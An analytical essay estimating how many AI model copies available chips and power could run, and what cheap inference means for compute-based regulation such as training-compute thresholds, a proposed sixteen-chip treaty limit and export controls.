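Earlier forecasters often estimated how many copies of a model could later run on the chips used to train it. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, reviews several of these estimates. The clearest is by Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, who calculated that the cluster used to train GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of the model.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, compared with two for running the model. If the cluster runs the model as efficiently as it trained it, the number of parameters cancels out:

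**copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second for each copy)**

Davidson's assumptions imply about 10^13 training tokens. If training takes 115 days and each copy runs at 10 tokens per second, the formula gives 302,000 copies. A bigger model needn't mean fewer copies, because the cluster that trained it was bigger too. Davidson assumed that each new generation would train on ten times as much data, so the count rises to 3 million for the next generation and 30 million for the one after.

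The weak point is the assumption that chips run as efficiently in inference as in training. They usually reach a smaller share of their rated speed in inference because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. If that share falls from 40% in training to 10% in inference, the number of copies that could run falls by three-quarters.

*Counting AGIs* also makes an estimate by assuming that a model's operations per token stay in fixed proportion to its total training computation. Using GPT-3's proportion, it estimates that a future training cluster could run only 7,800 to 90,000 copies. By the formula above, this amounts to assuming that future models will train on no more text than GPT-3 did. The post calls this its least appealing method.

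Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one human-speed copy. *Counting AGIs* lists benchmarks from 1.2 tokens per second, a person's typing speed, to 13.3, Davidson's generous estimate for writing, speaking and thinking combined, so the choice of benchmark alone can change the count elevenfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used 1.7 tokens per second and assumed that the price per token would stay flat as models improved. Those assumptions helped him reach an estimate of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

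The post also proposes adjusting for "capabilities per token". A model that scores 0.001 needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person to do the same work. The printed formula divides the number of copies by this term when it should multiply, so a less capable model would appear to allow more copies.

### Counting OpenAI's digital workers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimates that adjustment from real tasks. It first works out how many tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day:

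1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for inference, enough for around 10^25 operations a day at realistic utilisation.
2. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
3. As a check, ChatGPT handled around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other software that uses the model, that is 20 trillion tokens.

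Combining the two approaches gave a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI could supply the equivalent of 80 million workers if GPT-5 needed as many tokens as a person to do the same work. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of human work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could supply the equivalent of only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

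The final estimate was 7 million AI workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers could do only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. The METR figures imply that GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person, so its capability per token was between 0.03 and 0.3 times a person's.

Epoch AI compares this with a count based on the brain. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s per worker, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would support about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000. The brain count is also based on each worker thinking for 24 hours a day, while the token count is based on eight. With eight-hour days for both, the gap is about 20-fold.

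That gap is further evidence that current models use less computation than the brain is estimated to use, at least on work they can do. Based on its assumed size and METR's token counts, GPT-5 used 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 operations on software work that takes a person an hour. Averaged over that hour, this is about 3 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^14 operations per second. The top of that range is about a sixth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

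### The AI 2027 forecast

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how many AI copies could run in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean expected the world's AI chips to grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. This total would grow 2.25-fold a year because each year chipmakers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area and make it 35% more efficient.

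The leading company would have 15% to 20% of the total, or 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents, and would use 6% of its share to run AI researchers. That 6% is about a million H100-equivalents, which would support about a million copies at roughly one H100-equivalent each. Each copy would think 50 times as fast as a person.

These chips would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed, but only if software became much more efficient and the company used specialised inference chips. Dean said the later parts of the forecast, including this one, depend far more on the scenario than the estimates of chip production do. The early forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 was fairly close to Epoch AI's figure of 15 million, which The Decoder reported in January 2026 in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

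| Count | Chips included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | All of the cluster that trained GPT-4 | 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second |
| Dean | 6% of the leading company's chips in late 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
| Epoch AI on OpenAI | OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 | 7 million workers |
| Li, most capable models | All AI chips from 2025 to 2027 | 30 to 170 million copies |
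| Li, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Same | 1.9 billion copies |

The totals appear to conflict mainly because they cover different chips. The OpenAI figure, for instance, covers one company's inference chips, while Li's covers nearly every chip the industry will make in three years.

### The share of chips left for running copies

Companies also need chips to train new models and run experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to forecasts that assume a whole training cluster would be used to run copies. A company that wanted its AI researchers to build a better model would need that cluster to train it. The article suggests that about 60% of AI companies' computation goes to serving models.

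Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI put OpenAI's share for inference at 44% in 2025. In Dean's scenario, the leading company uses only 6% of its computation to run AI researchers, but 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate training data. Running ten times as many copies would take 60% of the company's computation and leave too little for the experiments and everything else.

Applying OpenAI's 44% inference share to all the chips in Li's count lowers the range for top models to 13 to 75 million copies. No single company would have all those chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, or 8.5% of the world's total. A company with 8.5% of Li's chips that used 44% of them for inference could run 1 to 6 million copies of a top model.

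### Counting by power

The second method needs only the power supply and the watts per copy. The AI chips in use in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder. Dean projected 62 gigawatts for all AI data centres by the end of 2027, so 100 gigawatts is a plausible total for soon afterwards:

| Power per copy | Copies on 100 gigawatts | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|
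| 10 kilowatts | 10 million | 42 million |
| 1 kilowatt | 100 million | 420 million |
| 20 watts, like a brain | 5 billion | 21 billion |

The power per copy has to include cooling, networks and everything else at the site. Nvidia's figure of 2,500 watts per chip for a Rubin site includes all of these, though a GB300 site probably needs somewhat less. If 33 million GB300s can run 30 to 170 million copies of a top model, each copy would use about 0.5 to 2.8 kilowatts at 2,500 watts per chip, which is close to the middle row. The illustrative $10 hour of agent work implied about 7 kilowatts, but that estimate includes the seller's profit because it started from selling prices.

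Cheaper models are already close to the bottom row. In AgentPerf, GB300s ran 61,400 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per megawatt, or about 16 watts per agent. That works out to only 940 watts per chip, so the figure probably leaves out much of the site's power. At 2,500 watts per chip, each agent would use 43 watts, about twice as much as a brain.

The agent uses little power because it does far fewer operations than the central estimate for the brain, so its low power use doesn't mean that chips have nearly caught up with the brain's energy efficiency per operation. The agent also can't do everything a person can.

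The power method can also check Li's chip count. At 2,500 watts each, 33 million chips would need about 80 gigawatts. That is more than Dean expected all AI data centres to have by the end of 2027, so some of the chips might have to stay off until more electricity is available.

### How far the energy supply could grow

Sunlight sets a very high limit on the number of copies. It reaches the top of the Earth's atmosphere at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Turning 1% of that into electricity would provide 1.7 × 10^15 watts, about 170,000 times as much as AI chips used in January 2026. That is enough to run 1.7 trillion copies at one kilowatt each.

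Reaching even 1% would require covering an area equal to roughly a third of the world's land with solar panels that convert a fifth of the light reaching them. If the power available for AI doubled every year, close to the pace Dean projects, it would take about 17 years to reach 1%.

Far more solar power is available in space. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of it. Nobody knows how to build industry on the scale needed to collect a large share of that power, so the Sun's full output is a physical limit and is little help in forecasting this century.

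The number of AI copies that could run is the available power divided by the power each copy uses, so a hundredfold increase in power and a tenfold cut in watts per copy would together allow a thousand times as many copies. But power can grow only as fast as people build power stations, data centres and chip factories, while better software can increase the number of copies on existing chips.

### Trading number for speed

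An operator can use the same chips to run many slow copies or a few fast ones. In the MLCommons results for Vera Rubin, raising each copy's speed from 32 to 161 tokens a second cut the number of copies by a factor of about 300.

An estimate of how many copies could run therefore means little without their speed. According to Nvidia, AgentPerf tests each system at two speeds, 20 and 60 tokens a second per agent. The figure of 57.5 agents per chip is presumably for the slower speed. The copies in Dean's forecast would be much faster than either, at 500 words, or about 670 tokens, a second. Ordinary GPUs that can run fifty million copies at human speed can't just run a million at 50 times that speed instead, which is why Dean's forecast relies on specialised chips.

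Speed is worth paying for when each step depends on the one before. A line of reasoning a million tokens long takes almost nine hours at 32 tokens a second, but 25 minutes at 670. Adding more copies at 32 tokens a second would not shorten it. For sorting a million unrelated documents, many slow copies work just as well and cost much less.

### Why more copies may add little output

In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page, Phil Trammell argues that limits on dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. Trammell says that models of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, leave out these limits.

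Simple arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. If a share s of a project has to happen in sequence and N copies can split the rest evenly, then:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)**

When 1% of the work is sequential, a hundred copies finish about 50 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies finish only about 100 times as fast. Even these speedups are too high, because the formula assumes that splitting the work and combining the results take no effort. But the formula can also understate how useful extra copies are, because people with more workers often take on more projects instead of rushing a single one. A million copies could do a million separate jobs without waiting for each other.

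Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten copies reviewing a design could all miss a problem that one of ten people with different training might notice. Giving the copies different instructions or using several models would help, but the thousandth copy will usually add less than the tenth.

The quality of the work limits the value of copies more directly. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If people have to check the work, they can quickly become the bottleneck. If 100 million copies running around the clock each finished one task an hour, and a person spent five minutes checking each result, the checking would take about 35 million full-time employees.

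It is also unclear who would pay for so much work. Li and Bye calculate that selling only 20% of the computation at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. AI companies' revenue has been growing fivefold a year, but even at that pace it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

Current prices are unlikely to last that long, given how fast they have been falling. Dean's figures for AI data-centre spending from 2025 to 2027 add up to about $2 trillion, so a fifth of the hardware would cost around $400 billion. At today's prices, that hardware would earn 6 to 13 times its cost every year, so competitors would probably undercut those prices. Li and Bye's revenue figure is better read as a sign that prices must fall for all these copies to find work.

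Buyers currently want more tokens than the industry can supply, and Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, companies will use nearly all the copies their chips can run, starting with the work that pays best. If demand slows while the chips planned for 2027 still arrive, many chips could sit idle or run copies whose work is worth little more than the electricity they use.

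## Testing what cheap inference does to compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through its hardware or through the amount of computation a developer uses. The supply of chips limits how many AI copies can run, so a government that controls chips has some control over who can run AI and on what scale. Compute governance works best while AI chips are easy to count, come from a few factories and are useful mainly in large numbers. Cheap inference reduces the number of chips needed for a given amount of work, though it doesn't change how companies make them.

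### Why governments can keep track of chips

Very few companies can make a leading AI chip, whereas anyone can copy a program. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their circuits, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. China is building its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

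Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. A data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s is conspicuous because of its size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with the power of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working closely together, so a government that watches large data centres will see most of the important training runs. But inference may need only a few chips for each copy of a model, and the copies don't have to be near each other.

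### What the laws count

The EU and two American states use computation to decide which models need extra oversight. In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities", and therefore as posing a systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Its developer can contest the classification (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

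California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). In both states, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A federal executive order also had a 10^26 threshold, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, lists it as revoked.

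All these thresholds count training but not inference. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI ran 10^25 inference operations a day in 2025. If inference counted, that would match the EU's threshold every day and California's every ten days. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about four inference operations for every training operation, and warns that policymakers who leave out inference may underestimate a model's impact.

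The laws cover some uses of a model once its training has passed the threshold. California, for example, requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their frontier models internally. But under the California and New York laws, a model trained below the threshold does not become a frontier model, however much inference is run on it.

A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. As training budgets grow, it covers more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. At the same time, better software lets smaller training runs match older, larger ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match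 today's 10^26-FLOP models with 10^25 FLOP in about two years and with 10^24 in about four.

Lawmakers anticipated some of this. The European Commission must amend its threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. SB 53 also includes a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need additional legislation.

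### Ord's case that inference weakens training thresholds

A user can get better answers from a small model by letting it work for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could undermine thresholds based on training. He uses a rule of thumb to compare the two:

**effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × extra orders of magnitude of inference**

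Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and a user then spends 10,000 times the usual computation on each answer. By Ord's rule, those four orders of magnitude of inference are worth 2.8 of training, so the model performs like one trained with almost 10^27 FLOP. In the studies behind the rule, each order of magnitude of inference is worth between 0.5 and 1 of training, so the model could perform like one trained with anything from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

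Developers have other ways to stay below a training threshold. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model after training. Extra inference is the only method on their list that requires no additional training.

Ord's example is close to the limit of where the rule applies, because many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of computation. An older model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more computation, but AI companies have been quickly raising the amount that models can use. OpenAI showed o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

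Falling prices make the problem worse. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget buys ten times as much of it for each answer, which by Ord's rule improves abilities about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A regulator who wanted to cover the same abilities would have to lower the threshold to about a fifth of its previous level.

Adding inference to the threshold would be difficult. Current laws regulate models, while a combined threshold would regulate how people use them, so the same model could be above it for one customer and below it for another. Ord suggests a possible compromise: a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this would be more complicated and leave more borderline cases.

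His argument also implies that controlling chips matters more. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given ability, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Anyone who stole the model or downloaded an open one would still have to pay for that inference. Limits on hardware may therefore become more useful as training thresholds become less so.

### A limit of sixteen chips

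Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, propose a strict limit on hardware. Their draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Owners would have to keep any chip cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.

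Scher and colleagues chose the limit of sixteen H100s with training in mind. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own them. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, the chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored cluster of this size would therefore be too slow for a banned training run. They describe their numbers as best guesses and say the limit might have to fall to eight.

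The limit has a very different effect on inference. Sixteen H100s do about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so the number of human-level copies they could run depends on where in the brain range the requirement falls:

| FLOP/s per copy | Copies on sixteen H100s at full speed | Copies at 10% utilisation | H100s needed for a million copies at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1,600 | 160 | 10,000 |
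| 10^15 | 16 | 1 | 1 million |
| 10^17 | 0 | 0 | 100 million |

If running a copy at human speed takes 10^17 FLOP/s, sixteen chips worth half a million dollars could run only one copy, at about a sixth of that speed. If it takes 10^13 FLOP/s, the same chips could run the equivalent of a large company's staff without any inspection.

Current models are towards the top of the table. At the rate estimated for GPT-5 on software work, sixteen H100s at 10% utilisation could do the work of about 8 to 530 people, though only on tasks GPT-5 could already do.

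The proposal also limits an unmonitored cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the total for sixteen H100s. Scher and colleagues included this to prevent people from spreading a training run across several small clusters, but it would also restrict inference. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 1,600 gigabytes at 8-bit precision, so it wouldn't fit. At 4 bits it takes up 800 gigabytes and would fit, with some room left for users' conversations.

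An operator could also divide the work between many sites. A hundred rooms with sixteen H100s each would cost about $50 million and could run 1,600 copies, even if each copy needed 10^15 FLOP/s. The draft treaty forbids breaking up a large cluster to avoid monitoring, and treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But separate copies can do useful work with little communication, so inspectors would have few signs that the rooms belonged together.

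Better software would weaken any fixed limit. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a regulator would have to cut the limit by two-thirds each year to maintain the same protection. A limit that started at sixteen H100s would fall below one H100 in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms too. They warn that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments will have to control inference as well as training, using more invasive measures.

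### How quickly abilities spread

Many useful models already run on hardware far below that limit. Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that costs under $2,500, could run open models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on the science test GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarises this as frontier performance reaching consumer hardware within a year.

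The true delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The measurements also end in August 2025. In a 2026 talk reported by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that one RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models, in about 18 months, by late 2027. He called the estimate conservative, but this is one practitioner's prediction.

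Falling costs help the largest companies too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys better performance, which benefits everyone, including those with the biggest budgets.

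Pilz and colleagues wrote about training, but the same reasoning applies to inference. If running a copy becomes ten times cheaper, a hobbyist who could afford one copy can run ten, and a company that could afford a million can run ten million. The company can still run a million times as many copies as the hobbyist. It can also use longer reasoning or larger models to do things that no hobbyist can yet.

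Large developers are therefore likely to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing those developers can address the most severe risks for a while, and that governments should use the time before the abilities spread to prepare defences. If the gap that Epoch AI measured applies to dangerous abilities, governments could have less than a year after the first model appears, unless the developer's best model is too large or too expensive to imitate.

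The leaders' advantage helps more against some dangers than others. In cybersecurity, a company with a better model may be able to find and fix weaknesses before attackers with worse models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. Someone making a pathogen only needs a model good enough for the purpose, and another company's better model doesn't help the victims much. Such risks are the hardest to govern through chips, because one copy of the model might be enough.

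### Why millions of copies still need data centres

Some risks come from running many AIs at once, such as millions of AI researchers, or millions of agents that post propaganda or search for security flaws. This takes far more hardware than running one copy at home. Li and Bye's tens to hundreds of millions of agents would use most of the AI chips the industry makes in three years.

At 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, a million copies need a million H100s, about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2026. Nobody could easily buy that many in secret. At 10^13 FLOP/s per copy, a million copies need only 10,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies could probably find that many in one place, but Ord points out that inference is much easier than training to spread across locations. An operator could put 16 chips at each of 625 sites, and every site would be within MIRI's proposed limit.

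Most large operators have no reason to hide, though, and governments could regulate their inference directly. Cloud companies could check who their customers are, keep records and cut off those who break the rules. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that the technology for fifteen is already in commercial use. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement, although a second rater gave the same rating to five of the seven mechanisms checked.

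Even when the technology exists, it may fail against someone who wants to defeat it. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a powerful state that runs its own data centres. A user who can fine-tune a model can also remove its built-in safeguards, although controls on the cloud platform may still work.

Checking customers' identities is also easier for training. A cloud company has only a few customers who want thousands of chips for months, but its inference services receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. Reading those requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run. Large-scale inference can therefore be governed in principle, but only with rules very different from today's training thresholds.

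### Export controls as a limit on copies

Export controls on chips limit how many copies of a model a country can run on its own hardware. At full utilisation, 100,000 H100s can run 100,000 copies if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10 million if each needs 10^13. The exporter can count the chips it sells, but how many copies those chips can run depends on software it doesn't control.

A threefold annual improvement in software would let the same 100,000 chips run 27 times as many copies after three years. The exporting country's chips would benefit just as much if both countries had the same software. Export controls can therefore preserve the exporting country's lead, even though they can't hold the other country to a fixed number of copies.

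Shipping rules also don't stop people abroad from renting chips or buying tokens over the internet. Scher and colleagues would let countries outside their treaty rent chips in member countries under monitoring, but they suggest banning this if it becomes a problem. Governments that want to limit the number of AI copies rather than chips would also need to control remote access.

Controls on chipmaking equipment have a longer-lasting effect than controls on chips, because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for much longer. The draft treaty would therefore normally let member countries trade chips with one another, but every country on its governing council, initially the United States and China, would have to agree to sales of chipmaking equipment.

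If Ord is right that the most advanced AI abilities will depend on heavy inference, export controls will become more effective in one respect. A country might download or steal the best model and still lack the chips to run many copies of it. Cheaper inference would gradually remove this advantage of export controls.

### Whether the rules cover unusual chips

Most of these rules count particular kinds of operations, which makes them hard to apply to chips that work differently. California and New York count both integer and floating-point operations, so their definitions cover the low-precision integer arithmetic that many AI chips use. The EU's text mentions only floating-point operations. An analog multiplication is neither an integer nor a floating-point operation. A spiking chip performs few operations, so counting them could make its training runs look small.

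The wording matters little for current training thresholds, because nobody has trained a leading model on analog or spiking hardware. Chips with a model built into them don't create a gap either, because they can't train anything and the computation used to train their model already counts. The wording would matter much more in a limit on inference hardware, if brain-like chips ever achieved the performance their developers hope for.

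The MIRI proposal deals with some of these cases. It counts the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't make a training run look smaller by using 4-bit arithmetic. It also covers hardware repurposed for AI. But it defines AI chips as a type of advanced chip, made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. An analog AI chip made with an older process would fall outside that definition, although the draft leaves the exact definition to a later annex. The draft also has no formula for converting analog operations into H100 equivalents.

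A limit written in FLOP/s has a larger weakness with ordinary chips, because it allows much more inference on new chips than on old ones. By Epoch AI's measure, a B300 does about five times as much agent work as an H100 for the same rated speed, and a GB300 does about ten times as much. MIRI's memory limit would reduce this difference but probably not remove it.

A regulator who wanted to limit inference could measure how many copies of a standard model a machine can run at a fixed speed. This test would measure what the limit is meant to control, and it would work for digital, analog and brain-like chips. The regulator would have to update the test regularly as models changed and use a separate version for chips with one built-in model.

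### What depends on the floor and what depends on speed

A sixteen-chip limit can permanently keep copies of a human-level AI inside monitored facilities only if the minimum computation each copy needs is high. If that minimum is 10^17 FLOP/s, a copy will always need about 100 H100s, however fast prices fall. If it is 10^15 or lower, the limit will eventually fail. The claim that large populations of copies need large data centres also depends on this minimum. At 10^11 FLOP/s per copy, a million copies would fit on 100 H100s, too few for governments to find reliably.

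Brain estimates can't establish the least computation AI needs, because they indicate only how much is probably enough. A government would take a large risk if it relied on the high end of these estimates to keep its rules effective.

The physical limits on chips affect how easily inspectors could find a small cluster. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts at their rated power. At the central estimate of the CMOS efficiency ceiling, chips with the same combined 16-bit speed would draw about 55 watts, roughly as much as a laptop charger. Inspectors couldn't find such a machine by looking for unusual power use or heat. But if chips keep improving at their recent rate, they won't reach that ceiling until the 2040s.

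The speed of the decline determines how much time governments have. Suppose the first human-level copies need 1,600 H100s each because they rely on very long reasoning. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a copy will fit within the sixteen-chip limit in about four years and on a single H100 in just under seven. If it falls tenfold a year, those times shrink to two years and just over three. The faster rate might leave too little time to negotiate a treaty.

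Speed also determines how often regulators must revise a training threshold, and how long they have to prepare after a leading developer discovers a dangerous ability. The advantage of large companies over small ones depends on neither the floor nor the speed, because at any price, a company with a million times as many chips as a hobbyist can run about a million times as many copies of the same model.
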